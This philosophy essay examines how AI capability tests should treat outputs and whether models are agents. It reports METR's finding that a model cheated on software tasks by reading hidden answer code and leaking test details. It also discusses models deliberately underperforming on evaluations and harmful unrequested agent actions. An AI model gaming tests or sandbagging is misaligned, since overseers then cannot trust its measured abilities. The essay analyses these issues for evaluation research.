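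The tester therefore has to compare explanations. If the model is adding, its output should change from 57 to 58, and if it is multiplying, from 782 to 816. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers need such comparisons. They say the better explanation is the one that better predicts what the model would do in other circumstances, and that testers have to look for inputs for which the explanations predict different outputs. Testing with 2 and 2 would be useless, since adding and multiplying both give 4. Harding and Sharadin present the two conditions as only one way to apply the definition, so the multiplying model is a problem for the test and not for CAMA itself.

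They admit other limits. Some tasks, such as translation, leave almost no room for an irrelevant change, because almost any change to the original text changes what the translation should be. It is also hard to say how much a question about memorised material must be reworded to make it new. Finally, a test of behaviour can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. If understanding a language and tracking which words tend to occur together led to the same outputs in all conditions, the test couldn't show which of them a model was doing.

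### What "directed at" adds

The phrase "directed at" comes from explanations of what people do. We may explain why Rosa is running to the station by saying that she wants to catch a train. This is a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by its goal. Harding and Sharadin say that their test keeps the spirit of an account by the philosopher Scott Sehon. As they describe his account, a goal explains an agent's behaviour well to the extent that it makes the behaviour rational, both in the actual circumstances and in similar ones. For example, the goal of catching the train explains Rosa's running well if she would have walked had she heard that the train was late.

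Sehon's account is about agents, which creates a dilemma for CAMA. If an output is directed at adding only when adding makes the model's behaviour rational, then only things that can behave rationally can meet the condition. That would exclude calculators and might exclude language models, so CAMA would not be neutral about agency. If "directed at adding" means only that the output varies with the sum and not with the wording, CAMA is neutral, but calling the output "directed" seems to add nothing to a description of that pattern.

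Harding and Sharadin lean towards the thinner meaning. They call the condition "trying" for convenience and say nothing depends on whether it deserves the name. They compare their approach to *instrumentalism*, which treats talk of trying as a useful way to predict behaviour. They admit their notion is thinner than the usual philosophical one, which often involves the will.

This is a fair answer to someone who dislikes the word "trying", but it is less helpful when we have to distinguish a bad attempt at one task from a good attempt at another. Suppose a model never carries when it adds, so it gives 52 for 27 + 35 instead of 62. "Adding without carrying" predicts all of its answers, including the wrong ones that "adding" fails to predict. If the best explanation is the one that predicts best, none of the outputs is directed at adding, and the tester must discard them all, including the mistakes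 that ought to count against the model. Any systematic mistake can be redescribed in this way as success at some other task.

We wouldn't reason like this about a child. A child who leaves out the carry is trying to add, and we can tell partly because, when corrected, she accepts that she got the sum wrong. This judgment seems to rely on the fuller notion of purpose. If CAMA needs that notion to count systematic mistakes as mistakes, then it assumes agency after all.

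But a tester doesn't need it. She already decides in step 1 what counts as success, and she can also list in advance the rival tasks that would excuse a wrong answer. For the school, the list could include refusing, copying and multiplying, but not adding without carrying, because anyone who needs a sum done would count that as adding badly. The tester's purposes then determine whether an output is a failed attempt or a different task, so the model doesn't need purposes of its own. The drawback is that two testers with different lists may reach different verdicts about the same outputs. That seems acceptable if they publish their lists, since they can then see why they disagree.

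How the model was trained may narrow the choice of description. If training rewarded it for correct sums, an account like Millikan's gives us a reason to say that it has a mechanism for adding that works badly, whether or not the model has intentions.

Harding and Sharadin also expect that testers will sometimes need to look inside a model. They write that if teleological explanations depend on a system's cognitive states, then whether an output is directed at φ-ing will depend on the computation that produced it. That would make the definition harder to apply, but not necessarily less neutral about agency. An engineer can find the circuit that adds in a calculator without believing that the calculator wants the answer.

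### When a model cheats on the test

Whether an output is counted as a failure or thrown away can make a large difference in practice. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This test usually produces a *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

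GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

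METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave about 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

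Neither METR nor Harding and Sharadin compare these figures with CAMA, but the three scoring rules resemble positions in the argument about the sums. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for any pass, however it was achieved, much as the orthodox analysis credits the copying model with adding. Discarding the cheating attempts resembles step 4. When a model reads the answer out of hidden code, the best explanation of its output is probably that the model is directed at passing the test and not at solving the problem. CAMA therefore seems to support the figure of 71 hours.

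The interval around that figure is too wide to be of much use. METR reports that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Harding and Sharadin warn about this situation, where a tester has rejected so many outputs that the rest are weak evidence. The remaining tasks may also be a biased sample. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs makes it look more able than it is.

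There is also a good argument for the ordinary rule. On a long software task, unlike a single sum, a model may work honestly for hours, make no progress and only then look for the hidden answer. Such a run contains a real attempt that failed as well as a successful attempt at something else, so discarding the whole run hides the failure. To apply CAMA properly, a tester would have to divide the run into separate attempts and specify in advance, in her test for step 4, where one ends and another begins.

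The right rule also depends on which ability is being claimed. Cheating can't be a success if φ is solving the task within its rules, but it is both an attempt and a success if φ is passing the test by any means. A company that wants to hire out the model as a programmer will care about the first ability, and one that relies on tests to supervise the model should care about the second. Neither has to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol meant to deceive anyone, because METR defines cheating by what the model does.

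METR instead based its overall judgement of the model on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure models at the top of the scale, but testers will still have to decide how to treat a run in which the model found the answer in a hidden file.

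## Whether the weights, the deployed system or the character is an agent

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model used other programs to read files and run code. Someone who asks whether GPT-5.6 Sol is an agent could therefore mean the *weights*, which are the numbers fixed by training; the *deployed system*, which is the weights and all the software around them; or the *character*, the somebody who seems to answer when a user types a question. These can differ in both what they can do and their agency.

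### Where the model stops

When Harding and Sharadin discuss what a model can do, they use its name to refer to its weights and its architecture, which sets out the calculations that use those weights. They leave out the hardware because people who say what GPT-4 can do hardly ever mention the chips it runs on. On this usage, two data centres that run the same weights are running the same model.

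What is left is the function from tokens to scores. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here p(i) is the chance that token i comes next, zᵢ is its score, and exp is the exponential function. T is the *temperature*, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that only "57" and "58" are serious possibilities, with scores of 2 and 1. The chance of "57" is about 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. The function returns the same two scores each time, and a random draw then selects the answer. That draw is outside what Harding and Sharadin call the model.

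The draw is one of the background conditions, which in a commercial product may also include instructions the developer inserts before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and programs that run any code the model writes. Users often can't see these additions. Harding and Sharadin separate the model from its background conditions because testers vary those conditions and still speak of one model. In 2023, for example, a team got significantly better results on a set of abstract puzzles by splitting the text into tokens differently, and we would naturally say that the same model did better.

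Harding and Sharadin turn this into a general rule, which they call the *fixed point* perspective. The more a feature stays the same across all tests of a model, the more sense it makes to count it as part of the model. If nobody ever tested GPT-4 without a certain search tool, the tool would be part of GPT-4. If a laboratory then started testing without it, the tool would become a background condition. They can accept this because they regard the model's boundary as largely a matter of convention and want the convention most useful to testers.

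They add that especially complex surrounding software, such as a program that chains together many calls to a language model, seems to create a new model. They present this as a consequence of the rule, but the rule is about what stays fixed, and a complex program can change from one test to the next. The claim follows only if testers treat the software and the language model as a single unit, which they probably do once a company sells the two as one product.

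The convention works well for ability claims, since a reader who knows what the tester held fixed knows what the claim is about. It helps less with agency because, on most views, whether something acts doesn't depend on how people test it. For example, examiners always let short-sighted people wear glasses in driving tests, but that doesn't make the glasses part of the driver.

### A model behind a perfect filter

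Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output of some kind. The model keeps an ability that the model and the filter together lack. They borrow a term from theories of dispositions and say that the filter *masks* the ability. Similarly, a glass in thick packing is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops the box.

Software can also add abilities. The core function only returns scores, so it can't send an email, but a system that contains it may be able to send thousands. If a system can lack an ability that its part has, and have one that the part lacks, we shouldn't assume that agency carries over from one to the other. An argument that the weights aren't an agent therefore doesn't settle whether the deployed system is one.

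The filter also makes it hard to say who refuses. Suppose the model produces harmful text and the filter, a separate program, replaces it with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The user will think the assistant refused, although the assistant had no part in the replacement. The filter may be a simple classifier that doesn't decide anything the way a clerk does.

### The character in the conversation

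That assistant is the third candidate. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses "character" for the person-like things that language models simulate, which at least appear to have stable traits. A developer usually sets up a character with written instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and further training can make one character the default. The same weights can also simulate a pirate or a strict headmistress.

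Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot's behaviour as role play. They discuss a model that plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A person who had thought of a teapot would have to say "teapot" both times. The character claims to have an object in mind, but the model need not have chosen one. Shanahan had already warned, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, that these systems can create an illusion of "being in the presence of a thinking creature".

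David Chalmers wants to discuss language models' beliefs and desires without first deciding whether they are real. In the abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models we interact with as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Roughly, a system quasi-believes that it is raining if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing this, whether or not it really does. A quasi-belief may therefore be a real belief. In Bay Area Science's notice of a May 2026 talk with the same title, Chalmers calls the models "at least quasi-agents", which makes it clearer that they may be agents in the full sense.

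Chalmers also attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, reports his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world may help to run the cart, but shoppers don't conclude that there is no cart. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that something spread across many machines can't be real, but it doesn't show that such a thing can act, because a shopping cart doesn't act.

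In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the blogger Benjamin Congdon (2025) argues that the prefix "quasi-" makes it too easy to attribute mental states. We could say, for example, that ELIZA, the psychotherapist program, quasi-desired to know more about its users. The difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like a matter of degree to him, and he believes philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have actual beliefs. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's quasi-desire predicts very little, since a user who changed the subject would soon find that the program was following its rules rather than her life story. But Congdon is right that calling a character a quasi-agent will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether it is an intentional agent.

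Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting character exists. Keeling and Street quote his argument that ten exchanges in a conversation may involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by a written record. They reply that two running copies of the same weights are exact functional duplicates, so a character might well persist from one to the other. They concede that this reply is weaker when a product sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Their main answer is that the character arises in the exchange between the user and whatever models take part, so Birch is wrong to look for it inside a model.

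Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Knowing that the Queen is intolerant and that Cadenza longs to follow her everywhere helps predict the game. But they deny that the Queen and Cadenza have minds, because an explanation with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, is simpler and more robust than one with four.

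They think a conversation with a chatbot has no such simpler explanation. The user isn't just talking to herself, as the castaway Chuck does when he talks to a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. They also reject the view that the model is a mind playing a mindless part. They conclude that the best way to predict what happens is to attribute beliefs and desires to the character itself. On a theory they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that is enough for the character to have beliefs and desires. They don't defend Dennett's theory, so they claim only to have made it plausible that characters have minds.

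Keeling and Street's case looks weakest when a model drops its character. If a model is playing a ruthless poisoner and the user asks for a real poison recipe, a polite assistant may suddenly appear and decline. The poisoner's desires would then be a poorer guide to the model's response than what training makes it do in any role, just as Callum's wish to be home for dinner may explain why Cadenza falls silent. Keeling and Street could say that the polite assistant is another, more persistent character. But its persistence across thousands of conversations has to come from something outside each of them, and the trained weights are the obvious source.

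### Learning from what happens next

The core function isn't an agent even in the causal sense, because a function has no effects until a machine computes it. To assess the weights fairly, we can treat them as a machine that only computes this function. The stricter criteria then classify the three candidates differently.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin distinguishes agents from other systems by how they learn, and concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs for individual inputs, such as labels for photographs. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it learns to use those effects to do well over a whole episode, such as a game. A chess program may give up its queen to win ten moves later. A program that labels photographs can't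 improve its later results by labelling one badly, because the label doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

The first stage of a language model's training is close to supervised learning. The next passage doesn't depend on how well the model predicted the last one, so a model with only this training fails Butlin's test. Later training with rewards is harder to classify. If the reward is for a whole answer, a model can learn to write out its working first because this improves what follows. That looks like an episode, although nearly everything the model reacts to is its own text. Training on tasks with tools is a clearer case. The model runs a program, gets an error message and has to act on that message, so it can learn that testing early helps later.

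The weights store what the model learned in such training, but they get later inputs only if other software picks the tokens, runs the tools and returns the results. The deployed system therefore fits Butlin's description better than the weights do. A character fits it only indirectly. For example, a pirate whom a user invented a minute ago has never learned from an episode, though the system that plays him may have.

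### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions on which a system can score higher or lower, rather than a single line between agents and non-agents. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. One system may score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so it may make no sense to ask which is more of an agent.

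A system is goal-directed, in Dung's minimal sense, if it aims for certain states in many situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Like Keeling and Street, he follows Dennett in counting a goal as real when attributing it helps to predict the system's behaviour. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, since it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. So a calculator can pass Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test without having a goal in Dung's sense. But he does attribute the goal of predicting text accurately to sufficiently complex language models.

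Autonomy and efficacy depend much more on the surrounding software. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start behaving by itself, and Dung says ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it. A high level of autonomy also requires learning, because otherwise the designer largely controls what the system does. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without someone else's help. A bare language model only outputs text, so it has none. If engineers connect the same weights to an email account and a timer, the resulting system can answer emails while its owner is asleep, so it has some autonomy and some efficacy.

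Dung measures planning by how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. Even minimal planning requires the system to have learned that some results are worth having only for what they lead to. Butlin finds this same kind of learning significant in reinforcement learning.

Intentionality, the most demanding dimension, is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Characters seem to meet this condition. If a user asks why the assistant recommended a certain train, it will give a reason, and it will often withdraw the recommendation if the user shows that the reason was bad. But this counts as intentionality only if the reasons belong to the system and cause what it does. The explanation might just be plausible text that had nothing to do with the choice of train.

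Dung's approach avoids some arguments that can't be settled. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but are plainly agents. A chatbot's inability to move anything therefore isn't enough to show that it isn't an agent. The drawback is that a profile of five scores doesn't give a yes-or-no answer.

### Beliefs and desires

Many philosophers would answer by asking whether the system has beliefs and desires and acts on them. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how they should be. He thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with both, because describing only their algorithms would miss what they can do. He allows that successfully explaining a system's behaviour in these terms may be only evidence that it is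 an agent. A driving licence is likewise evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive doesn't consist in having one.

List's test resembles Harding and Sharadin's, since both depend on what best explains a system's behaviour. But Harding and Sharadin's test requires only an explanation in terms of a task, such as adding, whereas List's requires one in terms of beliefs and desires, so a system could pass their test and fail his.

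Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have mental representations and dispositions to act. They discuss representations at greater length and call the evidence they review "not decisive". Their emphasis on representations leaves agency less certain than belief, since a system might represent the world in detail without having any tendency to act.

In 2025, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that systems like ChatGPT are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that whatever answers a question knows something, and that whatever knows something has beliefs. This argument depends on what "answer" means. The word may imply knowledge when a witness answers a question, but it doesn't when an answering machine answers the phone. Someone can therefore accept that ChatGPT answers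 questions in an undemanding sense without accepting that it knows anything.

At the other extreme, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs a literal meaning. It accepts that people can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. For example, an examiner who believed GPT-4 had no intentions could still mark its exam and find enough right answers for a pass.

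On belief-and-desire accounts of agency, it is easier to attribute beliefs to the weights than desires. Whichever part the model is playing, it can draw on the same stored information about Paris. But the same weights will play a salesman who wants us to buy a car and a friend who wants us to keep our money, and neither desire seems to belong to the weights. Some philosophers conclude that each conversation is a separate agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of desires for the whole model. A deployed system with a definite task is an easier case, because we can attribute to it a desire to complete the task and use that to predict what it will do next.

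### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require much more. They use a definition from 2009 with three conditions, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them. The first is *individuality*: the bacterium makes its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The second is *normativity*: sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because it has to keep itself going. The third is *interactional asymmetry*: the bacterium itself changes its relation to its surroundings by swimming. A hospital patient may have her needs met without satisfying this condition, because the nurse is the one who acts.

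Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models don't qualify as agents, because people build them and keep them running, their standards come from a training procedure that people designed, and they mostly react to prompts. It is also hard to say which individual would be the agent. The candidates include the text as it is transformed, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which could run other computations just as well.

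The deployed system has a slightly stronger claim to being an agent than the bare model. Engineers give models external memory, planning procedures, ways of checking their own work, tools and access to other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. They accept that these engineering additions make the system more of a source of its own behaviour, because it can rewrite the text that steers it, but in their view it still lacks individuality and norms of its own.

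One account describes the character as a phantom. Conversation depends on each side anticipating the other, and people are used to filling in for an absent partner, as when someone rehearses an argument with a friend who isn't there. A chatbot supplies real words for the absent partner, so the experience of talking is genuine even though no agent is replying.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't insist on metabolism, since they think human agency also rests on a network of habits that sustains itself. A character also sustains itself in a small way, because each line it speaks goes back into the text and makes similar lines more likely. They would presumably answer that the character still isn't an agent, because nothing is at stake for it. That seems right about the pirate, who loses nothing when the user closes the window, but it means their account depends more on having something at stake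 than on self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents but say that the models can translate and explain jokes. They reconcile these claims by distinguishing *operations*, which machines carry out, from *actions*, which agents perform. A *task* is anything that can be either, depending on who or what does it. When φ is a task, "M is able to φ" leaves open whether M's doing it is an operation or an action.

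### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption in all these accounts that agency is to be found in the candidate itself. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency depends on who treats whom as an agent and in what setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's 2001 claim that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", which would rule out Dung's dimensions. Some languages make such treatment easy to observe. Samoan speakers, for example, can mark the subject of certain verbs in a way that gives clues to whether they regard it as an agent.

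Timaite and Castelle also mention a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot found it agent-like and others didn't. On their view, the two groups could disagree without either having overlooked a fact about the software. Their account explains well why people talk about the character and the branded product as agents, while hardly anyone treats a file of weights as one.

Timaite and Castelle's account is less convincing as a replacement for the others, because people can be wrong about what they treat as an agent, as they were when they treated storms as angry. Timaite and Castelle can reply that a community's holding something to account is a social fact, not a mistaken theory about how that thing works inside. But this doesn't answer Butlin's question of whether a system has learned to use the effects of its outputs, which doesn't depend on how anyone treats the system.

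None of these writers judges all three candidates separately. Applied to each, their criteria give roughly these results:

| Account | Weights | Deployed system | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin: learning to use the effects of outputs over an episode | No after prediction training alone; arguable after reinforcement learning | Yes, if it learned on tasks with several steps | Only through the system that plays it |
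| Dung: five dimensions | A minimal goal, but no autonomy or efficacy | Higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning, depending on the software | Gives reasons, but may not act on them |
| Beliefs and desires (List; Keeling and Street) | Perhaps beliefs; no single set of desires | Plausible when it has a definite task | Plausible if successful prediction is enough |
| Barandiaran and Almendros: a self-maintaining individual | No | No, though added software helps with one condition | No |
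| Timaite and Castelle: social ascription | Hardly ever treated as an agent | An agent where people treat it as one | An agent where people treat it as one |

### How opinion has moved since 2024

In 2024, Harding and Sharadin wrote in a footnote that it was "widely accepted" that current models were not agents. Around the same time, Barandiaran and Almendros complained that philosophers and companies often assumed without argument that these models were. The two remarks are easier to reconcile if Harding and Sharadin meant intentional agents, since Barandiaran and Almendros were objecting to looser uses of the term, such as Luciano Floridi's description of these systems as "agency without intelligence".

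Denying agency has become one position among several that need an argument, so a footnote like Harding and Sharadin's would need more defence now. List, in the 2025 version of his paper, and Cappelen and Dever argue for agency. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues criticise the arguments meant to debunk talk of minds in language models. There are still sceptics, including Birch, Timaite and Castelle. A handful of papers also isn't a survey of opinion, and people who think the answer is obvious probably don't write papers about it.

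Part of the reason is that people are now judging different systems. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), compares early versions of ChatGPT with agents built on GPT-4. The early versions only reacted to prompts, and Chai and Railton think we can hardly call that intelligent agency. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may look up showtimes, read reviews and consider what the person liked before, without being told to.

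Chai and Railton also set a low bar for being some sort of agent. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. By this standard, a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room have some claim to be agents, and a tool-using language model has a stronger one. But they also say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and they regard the unity of the self in AI agents as an unsolved problem. Someone could accept their whole paper and still agree with Harding and Sharadin that models aren't agents in the sense that people are.

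### What long tasks show

The best new evidence comes from systems that work on a task for a long time without help. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that this is difficult because mistakes pile up when there is no user to notice and correct them, as there is in a chat. If a task has a hundred independent steps and a system gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it will get through all of them only about 13 per cent of the time. A system that regularly finishes such tasks must either make far fewer mistakes or notice and repair them, and we would expect something goal-directed to repair its mistakes.

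Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether language models could work even "as if" they were agents. METR's uncertain results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that systems can now complete software tasks that would take a person hours. This is evidence of planning and learning from feedback, so it supports agency on Butlin's and Dung's accounts. But it is evidence about the deployed system. If a simple program repeats the goal to the model before every step, the program may be keeping the work directed at the goal, as Leonard's notes do for him.

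The length of a task in human working time proves little about agency by itself, since a pocket calculator also does in a moment what would take a person much longer. Finishing a long task also doesn't show that the system chose its goal. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to choose steps and plans. Human employees also work towards other people's goals, but they can ask themselves whether to keep the job. Chai and Railton consider it an open question to what extent larger models alone will produce reliable long-term planning and independent decisions.

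In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents took harmful actions that nobody had requested. An unrequested action may still serve a requested goal, so it doesn't show that a system has goals of its own. Testers could learn more by changing the task while the system is working on it. If they block its usual method and it finds another, that supports the claim that it is pursuing a goal. If they then cancel the task and it carries on, they will need to find out whether it wants the result or failed to register the cancellation.

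## What changes if a model is an agent

Testers may one day have to apply today's definitions of capability to a model that everyone agrees is an agent. Harding and Sharadin call their conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA) "future-proof" because it comes from a mainstream theory of what agents are able to do, so they expect it to still apply to later models with more agency.

We shouldn't assume that a theory of ability adapted for things that aren't agents will still work for agents. CAMA replaces trying with the condition that an output is directed at φ-ing, so whether it works for agents depends on whether this condition plays the same role as trying. The answer also depends on the sense of "agent". Nothing changes if a model is an agent only in the causal sense, since GPT-4 already is one.

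### When trying is more than a pattern in the output

An intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires. If a model becomes one, whether it is trying to do something is a fact about the model beyond any pattern in its output. CAMA's behavioural test checks only for a pattern, namely whether the output changes with relevant changes in the input but not with irrelevant ones. In an agent, trying and this pattern can each occur without the other.

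Suppose a tester gives such a model 100 conjectures to prove. It works hard on all of them, proves 20, and answers the other 80 with "I couldn't find a proof." Those 80 answers are the same whatever the conjecture, so they look like refusals. If the tester excludes them, she will record 20 successes in 20 attempts, when the model really succeeded in 20 out of 100. A theorem-proving program without beliefs or desires might print the same message after a long search. The tester can simply decide to count that program's message as a failure, but if the model is an agent, she can be wrong about whether it tried.

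Pretence causes the opposite mistake. A pupil wants to stay in the lower mathematics class with her friends, so she adds each pair of numbers correctly but writes down one less than the sum. She gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34. Her answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they meet both conditions for adding. Her teacher concludes that she tries to add and fails. The teacher may notice that "adding and then taking away one" predicts the answers better, but she probably won't notice anything if the pupil varies her mistakes and copies those of weak pupils.

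The teacher would learn more by changing what the pupil stands to gain. If the pupil's answers improve as soon as her friends move up a class, her earlier answers depended on something unrelated to sums. Those earlier answers then fail the second condition after all, as long as the teacher counts her friends among the irrelevant things to vary. Harding and Sharadin's own advice might keep a tester from doing the same with a model. They say that testers should change the input only in ways the model could encounter in use, and a model in use may never encounter a situation in which its score matters.

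Animal psychologists use a similar method. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less, while one that was pressing from habit should carry on. Dung mentions these experiments as a way to detect *goal-directed control*, in which a system chooses an action by working out its consequences and how valuable they would be. He adds that researchers can also examine the algorithm if the system is an AI.

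Harding and Sharadin leave open what the right test would be for models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, and for systems that have a language model as one component. Both are among the strongest candidates for agency, so we can't rely on the behavioural test for future models, and Harding and Sharadin don't claim that we can. The definition does better because, if a model has intentions, they will usually be the best explanation of its output, so "directed at φ-ing" will come close to meaning "trying to φ".

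If a model literally tries to do things, an old difficulty returns. Kittle mentions that trying too hard seems to spoil some performances, as when a tennis professional thinks about her stroke and loses her rhythm. CAMA can accommodate such cases because it requires success only under some set of background conditions, which may include her being relaxed.

### A model that never tries

Developers already train models not to attempt certain things. In the usual method, people say which of two outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce what they would prefer. Harding and Sharadin think that this normally leaves a model able to produce hate speech if it tried, but makes it try much less often. The training changes the model much less than earlier training did, and the usual algorithms penalise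 large departures from its previous outputs. A little more training undoes the effect, and suitable prompts get round it.

Harding and Sharadin then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt gets the model to try. They think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. But the conditional might still be true, because the weights might still contain everything the model would need if it did try. This is like Lehrer's example of Larry, whose phobia of red sweets stops him from even trying to take one. Harding and Sharadin add that, with a notion of trying as thin as theirs, the conditional may not be definitely true or false.

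Harding and Sharadin's verdict on this case is open to question. Suppose two models always refuse to write hate speech, but an hour of further training would make the first write it again, while the second would have to learn how from the beginning. Harding and Sharadin accept that if a small amount of training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computing the training takes. By that standard, the first model still has something that the second lacks. They would count the retrained version as a new model, as they do whenever further training changes a model. But a company protecting the weights from theft would still be unwise to treat the two models alike, because a thief could retrain the first much more easily.

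As a repair, Harding and Sharadin offer to borrow Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that some action leading to φ-ing be practically available. For people, this depends on what they could reasonably decide to do, but for a language model Harding and Sharadin propose to measure it by probability. Given an input x and background conditions B, the availability of an action ψ is

A(ψ) = Σ P(y | x, B)

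where the sum covers every output y that counts as doing ψ, and P(y | x, B) is the chance that the model produces y. Suppose that three possible outputs count as insulting the user, with chances of 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004. The availability of insulting the user is then 0.02. If no text would count as doing something, such as lifting a box, that action is not available to a text-only model at all. Nothing that leads to hate speech is available to the perfect refuser, so the repaired analysis implies that it lacks the ability.

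Availability will rarely be exactly zero. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so every string of tokens has some chance too, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. "Available" therefore needs a threshold, but a very low one would let luck count as ability again, as in Kittle's case of Kasumi, who had a 0.01 per cent chance of hearing that she had won a prize.

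Kittle turns his charge of circularity into a dilemma for any added condition like this. If the condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, people like Larry will still be counterexamples. If it succeeds, the conditional is superfluous, because Kittle equates being able to try with being able to act, and the condition already explains the latter. The second half of the argument is less convincing for models. Suppose φ is writing a program that sorts a list correctly. The probability measures how often the model writes a sorting program of some kind, and we still need the conditional to establish whether such programs work.

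The first half is a more serious problem. Rosa would never read her sister's diary. It lies on the kitchen table every evening, and the chance that she will open it is as close to zero as the chance that Larry will take a red sweet. Yet Rosa is able to read the diary, while Larry isn't able to take the sweet. We can't tell the two cases apart by probability, which measures what people are likely to do and not why. Rosa and Larry differ in how they would respond to a good enough reason. If her sister disappeared and the diary might reveal where she had gone, Rosa would probably read it, but Larry couldn't take the sweet even if he had an equally good reason.

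The perfect refuser is like Larry in that, by hypothesis, no reason a user can put into a prompt moves it. But some people's principles are equally firm. A father might refuse to hurt his daughter whatever anyone offered or threatened. His hands work, and people might say either that he could hurt her but never would, or that he simply couldn't. If the perfect refuser is an intentional agent, both descriptions will be available for it too, and we can't use a low probability to decide which is better. If it isn't one, it has no principles to consider, and probability seems a reasonable measure.

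### What a failure shows

When an elevator fails to lift a load, an engineer has good evidence that it can't. But if Rosa doesn't sing at a party, she may just not feel like it, so her friends have little evidence that she can't sing.

A model's failure is weaker evidence of inability if the model might be holding back. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model is able or unable to solve problems of a certain kind. An unable model always fails, and an able one that does its best fails one time in ten. After a single failure, the probability that the model is unable is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. If there is an even chance that an able model will hold back and fail, its chance of failing rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The probability that the model is unable after a single failure is then 1 / (1 + 0.55), or about 65 per cent.

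Repeating the test may help little, because an agent with a reason to hold back on one problem usually has the same reason on the next. If an able model holds back either on every problem or on none, the probability that a failing model is unable cannot exceed two thirds, however many problems the tester sets. If the model instead made a fresh decision on each problem, ten failures in a row would make inability more than 99 per cent likely.

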